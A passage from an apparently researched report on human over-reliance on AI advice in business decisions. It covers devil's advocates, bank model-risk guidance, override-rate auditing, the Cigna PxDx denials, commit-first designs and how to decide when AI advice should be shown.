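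These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a real opponent. A committee should therefore look for a real opponent first. If members write down their unaided judgements before the meeting, the chair can see who disagrees and ask that person to speak first. If everyone has already read the AI's advice, there may be no dissenter left, and the next best choice is an appointed critic who has not read it.

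Another method is dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans that rest on opposite assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. The extra time may be worthwhile for a committee that worries about the assumptions behind an AI's forecast.

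A premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, lets a group challenge a proposal without anyone having to play the opponent. Just before the final decision, the chair asks everyone to imagine that three years have passed and the machining line has failed. The members spend five minutes silently writing down why, then read out their reasons in turn, and somebody checks the most plausible ones against the papers. If the group is using AI advice, the members should do this before they read the AI's list of risks. If they write that the landlord doubled the rent and the AI's list doesn't mention rent, they have a reason to check the lease.

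The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Supporters usually cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people who treated an event as certain gave more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible. But a longer list of reasons does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

### Giving the role to an AI

An AI system can also play devil's advocate, and since it has no career to protect, it can criticise the chief executive's favourite project as readily as anyone else's. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested such a system with 12 groups of four people in South Korea. In each group, three "seniors" could decide whether the one "junior" deserved extra pay. The groups discussed business choices such as whom to promote, once without AI and once with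 the system, which posted a counterargument after every eight messages.

When the AI took part, participants were more satisfied with both the discussion (5.55 against 5.10 on a seven-point scale) and the decision (5.89 against 5.31). Juniors also felt safer speaking (4.08 against 3.67), though that difference could be due to chance. The choices had no right answer, so the experiment could not show whether the groups decided better. People may feel more satisfied with a decision because they have heard some objections to it. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier research in which groups relied on AI more than individuals did, which is a reason not to assume that five members will be more careful than one.

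A larger experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), did measure accuracy. It asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each member knew some facts that the others did not, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by sharing information. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 stepped in when it judged that this would help. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, or argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It messaged either the whole group or members privately.

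All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without AI and in 56.5% of the groups with it, whichever way the AI sent its messages. The gain of 24 percentage points has a wide margin of error, from about 7 to 41. Part of the gain may arise because groups with AI were more likely to vote unanimously, and Córdova and colleagues counted a group as a failure if only two members chose the best candidate.

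The experiment also cannot show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because nearly all the participants with AI received a summary, most received a counterargument, and the researchers assigned no group to receive counterarguments alone.

GPT-5 was not given the candidates' ratings in this experiment, so the groups had no AI recommendation to over-rely on. The pump company's system, by contrast, has already recommended a decision. If the auditor asks it to attack its own advice, it may produce a fluent argument based on the same wrong contract date. She would do better to give the papers to a different model, without the recommendation, and ask for the three facts that count most against the proposal, with page numbers. Members can then check those facts.

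### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long used statistical models to price loans and measure risk, and American regulators have described what a proper challenge to one requires. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, called it "effective challenge". They defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), it depends on three things:

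- **Incentives.** The challengers should be separate from the people who develop the model, and their pay should reward critical work.
- **Competence.** They need the technical knowledge to analyse the model and should be familiar with the business that uses it.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority, enough standing in the bank and the support of senior management, so that somebody acts on what they find.

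Few people at the pump company have all three. The auditor is independent but may not be able to judge a sales forecast. The head of sales can judge one but doesn't want to challenge a forecast that would get him a new machining line. The regulators warned that people who use a model seldom challenge results that favour them. To test influence, they suggested looking for actual cases in which the challengers' work led the bank to change a model or how it used one. The pump company could ask how many decisions changed last year because somebody objected.

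The regulators also recommended comparing a model's results with those of another model, but warned that close agreement could give a bank a "false degree of comfort". Two committee members who agree after asking the same chatbot should be at least as cautious about their agreement.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, effective challenge should still come from people with expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. But the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it.

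It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a traditional model that estimates the risk of a loan, but not a chatbot that writes the case for buying a competitor. The regulators expect banks to choose their own controls for such tools, and in April they said they planned to ask for information about how banks use AI.

The three conditions are still a useful checklist for companies outside banking, but the guidance is mostly about whether the model is sound. A bank could validate a model thoroughly and still have managers who accept its output on the cases it handles badly, so a company also needs to review individual decisions.

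### When departing from the AI costs people money

Reviewers can cause decision-makers to rely too much on AI. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it. Other participants acted as their managers and set their bonuses. The researchers varied whether the managers could see all of the AI's recommendations, one or none. According to the press release on ResponseSource, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who went against the AI's advice, even when doing so was the better choice and led to a better result.

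The release does not report how much smaller the bonuses were. Bonuses in a laboratory may also differ from those in a company where managers know their staff. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post about the research, adds that managers were especially likely to penalise a departure that turned out badly.

Such a penalty can make a well-informed person over-rely on AI. Suppose a committee member loses £1,000 of her bonus if she follows the AI and the decision fails, but £3,000 if she departs from it and fails. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong about the machining line. Following it would cost her £600 on average (60% of £1,000) and departing from it would cost her £1,200 (40% of £3,000), so she follows it, although the company would be better off if she did not. With these penalties, she would depart from it only if she were more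 than 75% sure that it was wrong.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which people face a personal penalty whenever they depart from a recommendation. For example, a doctor might order a test because she fears the consequences of missing a disease that the algorithm had flagged. The penalty makes people follow the algorithm more often, and training them to spot its errors would not remove the penalty. In a planted-error test, a committee member facing such a penalty might notice a wrong contract date and approve the proposal anyway.

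Paying people to disagree with the AI would be just as harmful. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on bail, which determines whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An override therefore gives a manager some grounds for suspicion, but the manager needs to see the reasons for it to tell whether it was a good one.

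Reviewers should first judge a decision without knowing how it turned out or what the AI recommended. The pump company's auditor can give a reviewer the papers as they stood on the day of the decision, along with the member's decision and written reasons, after removing any mention of the AI. The reviewer records whether the reasons fit the papers and whether the member missed anything important. The auditor reveals the AI's advice only after this. Members who followed the advice should have to give reasons as full as those who did not, because "the AI recommended it" explains little about why the machining line is a good investment.

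The auditor can also test whether the company's managers penalise staff for departing from the AI's advice. She writes two versions of a report on a past decision, identical except that the AI recommended that decision in one and the opposite in the other. She gives each manager one version at random and asks for a mark out of ten. If the version in which the decision went against the AI receives lower marks on average, the company should change how it judges its staff before it trains them on the limits of AI.

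## What decision records and override rates can show

Tests, drills and second opinions take up executives' time, so a company can use them on only a few decisions. Routine records can cover every decision with little extra work. Companies often reduce these records to one figure, the override rate, which is the share of AI recommendations that people reject or change. On its own, this figure is very weak evidence of whether people rely too much on AI.

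### What the records contain

A good log records the AI's advice, the final decision, any changes, the reasons, and how long the person spent on the case. Lenders already keep similar logs for credit scores. *Model Management Best Practices*, a blog series by the credit-scoring company FICO, advises them to decide who may approve an override, count overrides monthly and give each one a reason code, avoiding vague codes such as "miscellaneous".

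Decision logs usually omit the person's unaided judgement, which is needed to calculate how much they rely on AI. Some systems never record it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and two buttons, one to confirm it and one to modify it. When an official confirms, the log does not show whether she had reached the same view herself or had formed no view. Company logs also omit private chatbot conversations, which executives may delete, as Krafton's chief executive did.

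### Why no override rate is right in itself

Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them, a rate of 2%. One has an excellent AI system and catches every error. The other has a mediocre system and overrides at random, without reading the files:

| | Excellent AI, careful reviewer | Mediocre AI, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
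| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 4 |
| Errors let through | 0 | 196 |
| Sound advice rejected | 0 | 16 |

Interpreting a real override rate is harder still, because the AI's accuracy can be difficult to judge. Officials agree with RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it flags go on to reoffend. Officials may be rubber-stamping its ratings, but it is also possible that most of the agreements concern prisoners rated as low-risk, and that officials prefer many false alarms to one missed danger.

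An average override rate also hides which advice people reject. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a tool in Kentucky that was meant to help more defendants go home before trial. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. A company should therefore break down its override rate by type of case. If the pump company's head of sales overrides the AI only when it recommends rejecting his own projects, his overall rate may look normal.

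### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The case of the American health insurer Cigna shows how useful it can be to record the time spent on each decision. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that a Cigna system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and that Cigna's doctors signed off the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that average speed, compared with about five years of full-time work at five minutes a claim.

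A doctor approved every PxDx denial at Cigna, so an auditor who checked only for a doctor's approval would have found nothing wrong. But the doctors spent 1.2 seconds per case, which is too short to read a patient's file. A long review time would prove much less, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. Cigna could already see how short the reviews were, since it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

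Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was simple software, not AI or an algorithm, and that it matched billing codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures after patients had received them. Denials through PxDx made up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. In a longer statement, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and that physicians can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code.

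If PxDx only applies a fixed rule, a doctor who spent ten minutes on a claim might often have reached the same result. The 1.2 seconds therefore show that the doctors' approval added almost no scrutiny, but not that the denials were wrong. At least one denial was wrong. Seven months after a patient's $350 vitamin D test, an independent reviewer overturned Cigna's refusal to pay for it. Such corrections are weak evidence about the other denials, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee later asked Cigna how many claims each doctor denied and how often patients appealed and won. Those figures would be more informative than the speed alone.

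Patients also sued. Under their insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California found in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the plan wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling does not establish what Cigna did, because at that stage the court had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true. The judge allowed some patients to pursue a claim for breach of duty. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment.

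In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. The case continues, and *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

### When more overriding makes decisions worse

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) gives companies alarmed by the Cigna case a reason for caution about pressing reviewers to override more often. The study covered 15 firms that hired people for routine service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to consider the rating without requiring them to follow it. Half of all new workers left within about three months, so the researchers judged a hire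 mainly by how long the person stayed. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies. The average exception rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The test lengthened stays by about 25% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

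The firms did not assign managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions. The researchers also could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices after a green applicant said no. They therefore looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the person chosen first. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers might have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster, but data from the firms that recorded output showed no sign of this. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that a manager's own knowledge may be worth more in complex jobs.

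Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested the same question in an experiment with 292 people, mostly students. Participants predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a mathematics test, using short profiles and a recommendation from a statistical model or another person. Participants who had to submit the recommendation unchanged were off by 17.4 percentile points on average. Others could adjust it and did so 63% of the time, but their average error was 18.0 points. The difference is small, but the adjustments did not improve accuracy.

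Participants who could adjust the AI's recommendations were also slightly less likely to do so when a recommendation was badly wrong. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 points off, and 64% of the rest. The changes they made were also smaller for the worst quarter (9.6 points) than for the rest (11.3 points).

This does not show that they were careless. They had the same facts about each student as the model, so a recommendation that proved badly wrong may have looked reasonable. Overrides are most likely to help when people have information that the AI lacks, and the log should record that information.

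### Reading several measures together

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining correction rates alongside the reasons for corrections and the time spent on reviews, and reading individual cases closely.

**Override accuracy** is the share of overrides that turned out better than the AI's advice would have. The pump company can calculate this only for projects that members approved against the AI's advice. The auditor also needs to examine cases in which members agreed with the AI, because over-reliance occurs there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements. If the auditor reads 20 accepted recommendations and finds two that the papers contradict, she learns more than she could from the override rate.

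**Comparing time spent with difficulty** shows whether members give harder cases more attention. A member who spends 20 minutes on a replacement furnace and 20 minutes on the company's first factory abroad is probably not adjusting for difficulty. The auditor should judge difficulty by something other than the member's own opinion, such as the length of the papers or how much blind second opinions differed. She also has to allow for members who read on paper.

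**Variation between reviewers** is informative only if they handle similar cases, ideally assigned at random. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that judges in Virginia varied widely in whether and how they followed algorithmic recommendations. Such differences do not show who is right. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes a study in which the few bail judges who beat the algorithm when they overrode it seemed to be better at picking out relevant information that it lacked, though the study covered only 62 judges. A company could look for the information its own best overriders use and show it to other reviewers.

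**A fall in override rates over months** can be a sign of fading attention. The market research firm IDC has warned that staff become less alert, and more likely to approve without proper scrutiny, when a system runs smoothly for a long time, Cyprus Mail reports. But overrides may also fall because people have learned when to trust the system. The benefit of the hiring test grew over time, which Hoffman and colleagues took as a possible sign that managers were learning to use it. If overrides and the time spent on difficult cases both fall, fading attention is the more likely explanation.

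Small numbers make all four measures less reliable. Suppose the committee overrides ten of 100 AI recommendations one year and four of 100 the next. Even if its members' behaviour had not changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The auditor can use planted errors to check whether a suspicious pattern in the log reflects a real weakness.

### When a measure becomes a target

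When a company sets staff a target for agreeing with an algorithm, close agreement is not evidence that the algorithm's predictions are right. The health insurer UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers, says that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

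Targets that reward independence from the AI would also be easy to meet without better judgement:

| Target | How people can meet it |
|---|---|
| Override at least 5% of recommendations | Change trivial details, such as a forecast of 14% to 13.9% |
| Spend at least ten minutes on each case | Leave the file open while doing something else |
| Be right in 80% of overrides | Override only obvious errors and let doubtful advice stand |
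| Agree more closely with other reviewers | Ask them, or the same chatbot, before answering |
| Keep the override rate steady from month to month | Add a few needless overrides in a quiet month |
| Give a reason for every decision | Ask a chatbot to write it |

The auditor should therefore use these measures to choose which decisions to reread, and the company should not use them to set bonuses. She can also change what she examines each quarter so that members cannot prepare for a particular check. The company should be equally cautious about speed targets, because every careful override makes a reviewer look slower.

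### What reviewing only exceptions hides

Many companies ask people to check only the cases in which the AI's confidence falls below a set level. In IDC's survey, between 70% and 74% of finance and accounting respondents, depending on the task, either reviewed only exceptions or kept people involved in most decisions. The survey combines the two approaches, so the share that reviews only exceptions is unclear.

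Under this arrangement, nobody checks the errors the AI makes confidently. Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 invoices and flags the 500 it is least sure about. Of these, 100 are wrong, and staff correct 90. If 1% of the other 9,500 invoices are also wrong, another 95 errors go through unseen, and the company has caught fewer than half of the total, even though its log shows an override rate of 18% and a catch rate of 90%. Similarly, Cigna's software paid matching claims automatically and doctors saw only the mismatches, so their review could not catch a claim that the software had paid by mistake.

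A random sample of unflagged cases would show how large this gap is. Staff could check 300 of the 9,500 invoices, mixed in with flagged ones so that they cannot tell which ones the AI flagged. If 1% of the unflagged invoices were wrong, staff would expect to find about three errors. If they found none, the company could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%, which could still mean more than 90 wrong invoices.

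## When to withhold AI advice

A company that finds its managers relying too much on AI advice can change when they see it, or withhold it. Training and warnings are meant to make managers more careful with advice they still see. Withholding the advice prevents them from relying on it too much, but also deprives them of good advice.

The pump company could withhold its AI system's advice from the investment committee in five ways:

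| Form of withholding | What a committee member sees |
|---|---|
| Never showing it | The papers alone, although the AI may still run so that the auditor can compare its answers with the members' |
| Commit-first | The papers, then the AI's advice once the member has recorded a judgement |
| A flag without a recommendation | The papers and a note such as "check the customer's contract", but no verdict or forecast |
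| Showing it only where it is reliable | Advice on replacing equipment, where the AI has a good record, but not on entering a new country |
| Withholding it at random | Advice on most live proposals, but none on a few that a lottery picks |

A member with a private chatbot can get round all five. People may also draw conclusions from missing advice. If members know the AI advises only on cases it handles well, they will take a missing recommendation as a sign that the case is difficult, which may be useful. If the AI only flags problems, they may assume an unflagged file is safe, which can lead to errors of omission.

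### The argument for commit-first

Commit-first changes only the order in which people see things, so it looks like a cheap way to protect their judgement. The argument for it depends on four claims:

1. Advice that people see early pulls their judgement towards it.
2. People know relevant things that the AI does not.
3. Some of that knowledge goes unused if they read the advice first.
4. Preserving it is worth more than the extra time and any good advice that people then reject.

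There is good evidence for the first claim. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 possible findings they could see in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI system flagged every finding that it rated at least 60% likely. The 11 radiologists who saw the flags with the X-ray reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for the eight who saw the flags only after recording their own diagnoses.

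Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% line shows the flag's effect more clearly. Radiologists who saw the flags early reported 48% of the findings just above the line and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 percentage points. For radiologists who answered before seeing the flags, the gap was 15 points (40% and 25%). They rarely changed their answers after seeing the flags, so their gap probably reflects real differences between the X-rays. The remaining 13 of the 28 points are a fair estimate of the flag's effect.

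The effect nearly disappeared for findings that needed urgent treatment. Radiologists who saw the flags early reported 67% of the urgent findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing the flags. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent ones. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence. If executives behave the same way, early advice may influence them more on medium-sized decisions than on the largest ones.

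### What people know that the AI does not

The second claim is true of only some decisions. If the finance director and the AI both judge a warehouse lease from the same papers, she may know nothing that the AI doesn't. But the head of sales may know that a customer is unhappy, which isn't recorded in any document.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models a person who treats an AI's signal as independent of their own information, even when the two overlap. Suppose a finance director starts with even odds on a project, reads a strong sales report and puts its chance of success at 70%. The AI has read the same report and also says 70%. If she treats this as separate evidence, she squares the odds of 7 to 3 and gets about 84%. Her estimate should stay at 70%, because the AI's figure is based on a report she has already taken into account.

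In the model, people always gain from seeing the AI's signal when it overlaps little with what they already know. When the overlap is moderate, it is best to withhold a weak AI's signal because it does more harm than good, but a strong enough AI is worth showing even though people count the shared information twice. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of the study in which radiologists made this mistake. They did not allow for the overlap between the AI's predictions and what they already knew, and they also gave the predictions too little weight.

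Even if the finance director records her judgement before seeing the AI's advice, she can still count the report twice. It would help if she also wrote down the facts behind that judgement, so that she could check whether the AI was citing the same ones.

### Whether that knowledge goes unused

People who read the AI's advice first may stop looking for evidence, or may interpret the evidence differently, as the nurses misled by AI predictions seem to have done. Fogliato and colleagues found a pattern consistent with radiologists relying more on advice they see early, among the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its flags early were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who gave their own answer first. When the AI was right, the figures were 96% and 94%. The groups were small, and the four-point difference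 could be due to chance.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked members of the public to judge whether statements derived from Wikipedia were true, and let them search the web. People who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true used outside sources less often than people who did not (for 63% of statements, against 69%) and spent less time on each statement (45 seconds, against 48).

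People lost very little of their own knowledge when they saw the AI's estimate. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often that knowledge alone would have pointed to the right answer. Seeing the AI's estimate lowered this rate by only 0.1 percentage points overall, which could be chance, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated very likely to be false. An executive may have more knowledge to lose than someone checking a stranger's claim on the web, but this result is a reason not to assume that early advice destroys what people know.

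### What answering first costs

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people over-rely less on AI when the system makes them think first. They showed 199 people recruited online pictures of meals, and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

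Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so Buçinca and colleagues combined them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
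| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think helped them resist wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen it. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also benefited less from good advice. By a rough calculation from the averages, they found the right ingredient in about 67% of meals when the AI was right, against about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

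Buçinca and colleagues found that the benefit depended partly on "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped people with both high and low need for cognition find the right ingredient. On the harder task of also finding the best substitute, people with a high need for cognition improved from 2% to 11%. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A company that adopts commit-first may therefore see the most benefit among managers who were already inclined to check.

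Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system could be due to chance. This is a milder reaction than the dislike reported in Communications of the ACM. The people who trusted and liked a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that lets its managers choose the design they prefer may end up with the one that protects them least from wrong advice.

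Commit-first can also make people defend their first answer too firmly. The veterinary radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's flags, and gave way in about 5% of disagreements. The AI was correct on about 94% of findings and these radiologists on about 90%, so they would have scored higher by giving way much more often. Correctness was judged by a majority vote of other radiologists, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable differences of opinion. The radiologists who answered first were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

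*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found the same trade-off when people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Showing the AI's advice later or only on request reduced over-reliance, but participants then rejected more correct advice or never saw it, and their overall performance did not change. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which also studied face matching, suggests that having people answer before they see the AI's advice might be especially useful for high-risk decisions, but calls the evidence preliminary.

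Asking people to answer before they see an AI's advice does not ensure that they notice when the AI is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with a system whose reliability gradually fell. Half saw its advice from the start, and half answered first. Only three people in each group mentioned the decline without prompting. Those who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers, although these were as good as before. An auditor could still have seen from the records of those answers that the system had become less accurate and the people had not.

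The extra time seems manageable. The two groups of radiologists averaged almost the same time per X-ray (189 and 191 seconds), though individual times varied so much that the study could have missed a real delay. If each member of the pump company's committee spent five minutes writing a judgement on each of 100 proposals a year, the total would be about 42 hours, or £8,300 at £200 an hour.

That money buys little if members write careless first answers because they know the AI's answer is coming. An article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, companies will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. Members might put more effort into a shorter task. Science News' *Is AI bad for critical thinking?* describes a small study in which people improved their critical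 thinking when they used a chatbot after working through only part of a problem. Members could perhaps note the three most important facts instead of reaching a full verdict, but the auditor would then have no unaided decision to compare with the AI's.

The fourth claim is therefore the weakest. These experiments show that commit-first reduces over-reliance, but not that it makes decisions more accurate overall. The better reason to adopt it is that it gives the company a record of unaided judgement, which is needed to calculate a reliance level.

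### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic laboratories have used a similar rule for years. In 2004 FBI fingerprint examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had started to see features in the blurred Madrid print that were not there, because they had already looked at Mayfield's prints.

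In 2008 the biologist Dan Krane and other scientists proposed a safeguard for DNA evidence called sequential unmasking. An analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. In 2015 the psychologist Itiel Dror, Krane and others extended the idea to other comparisons, such as fingerprints. Their version lets examiners revise a first reading within limits, as long as they record the change. After the Mayfield case, the FBI required its examiners to document their analysis of a crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's.

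The pump company could copy the order of work and the dated record. Its software would release the AI's advice only after a member had entered a verdict, a forecast and the facts behind them. The member would then enter a final decision, with a reason for changing the verdict or for keeping it against the AI's advice. Members might find it easier to change their minds if colleagues saw only the final decision, though this is untested.

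The company should not copy fingerprint examiners' limits on revision. The AI's forecast is evidence about how much a machining line will earn, so a sensible member will often move their estimate towards it. A suspect's fingerprint, by contrast, is not evidence about which marks are present in a blurred print, so an examiner can read the blurred print just as well without it.

### Flags, colours and direct answers

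An AI system can also direct people's attention without recommending a decision. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, the AI showed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

Players did better when they were told the best move or given only a flag than when they had no help. Being told the best move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Flags helped less immediately but led to better play afterwards. For expert players, a flag alone gave more than 70% of the benefit of a recommendation. Weaker players benefited less from flags and often needed to be told the move.

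Poulidis and colleagues think that recommendations reduced players' effort and broke their train of thought. The recommendations may also have led players into positions that they had not planned and did not understand. Similarly, managers who approve a machining line because the AI recommended it could end up running the project without having worked out why it should succeed. The results depended on a highly accurate chess program. A business system that flags the wrong page of a file would misdirect people's attention.

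A system might also choose which facts to show. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that reveals only some features of a case to help a person decide. This selection can still influence judgement, as the annotations did in the nursing experiment, though they had less influence than the predictions.

The trial with 72 physicians kept the recommendations and added signals about how far to trust them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical test questions and a coloured signal beside each recommendation. The colour depended on the average confidence that three AI models from different companies reported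 in the recommendation. Red meant that this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was higher but below 100%, and green that it was 100%.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy figure and the colours together, so it cannot show which helped. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a warning was more valuable than it would be with a good system.

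The colours are useful only if the models that set them can recognise the errors. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but they are more likely to agree with ChatGPT's own mistakes, because they were trained on much of the same material. A wrong recommendation could then be marked green. Before relying on the colours, the pump company should test them on its AI system's own past mistakes and count how many would have been marked red.

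Direct answers may also make people less vigilant later. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. According to Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, people who received direct answers relied on them more over time and then failed to notice even obvious errors, though the article does not give the size of the effect. MIT News quotes a report on another study, in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news without it. Chatbots that asked questions encouraged less reliance than those that gave answers. For a committee, this favours an AI that asks whether anyone has checked the contract date over one that gives a verdict, at least where members have time to look.

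### Working out which advice to show

Trying every possible way of showing advice would take too long. Agarwal and colleagues found a shortcut for yes-or-no decisions. They measured how often people are right when shown each level of AI confidence, and compared this with how often people would be right if they followed the AI.

If an AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true, and its probabilities are accurate, following the AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Agarwal and colleagues write *V*(*x*) for people's accuracy after seeing *x*. The best policy is to let the AI decide where *V*(*x*) is lower than the probability that following the AI is right, and to let a person decide where it is higher.

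They estimated *V* from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements, with estimates from GPT-4o. These are three points on the curve:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Right if everyone follows the AI | Right when people decide after seeing the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

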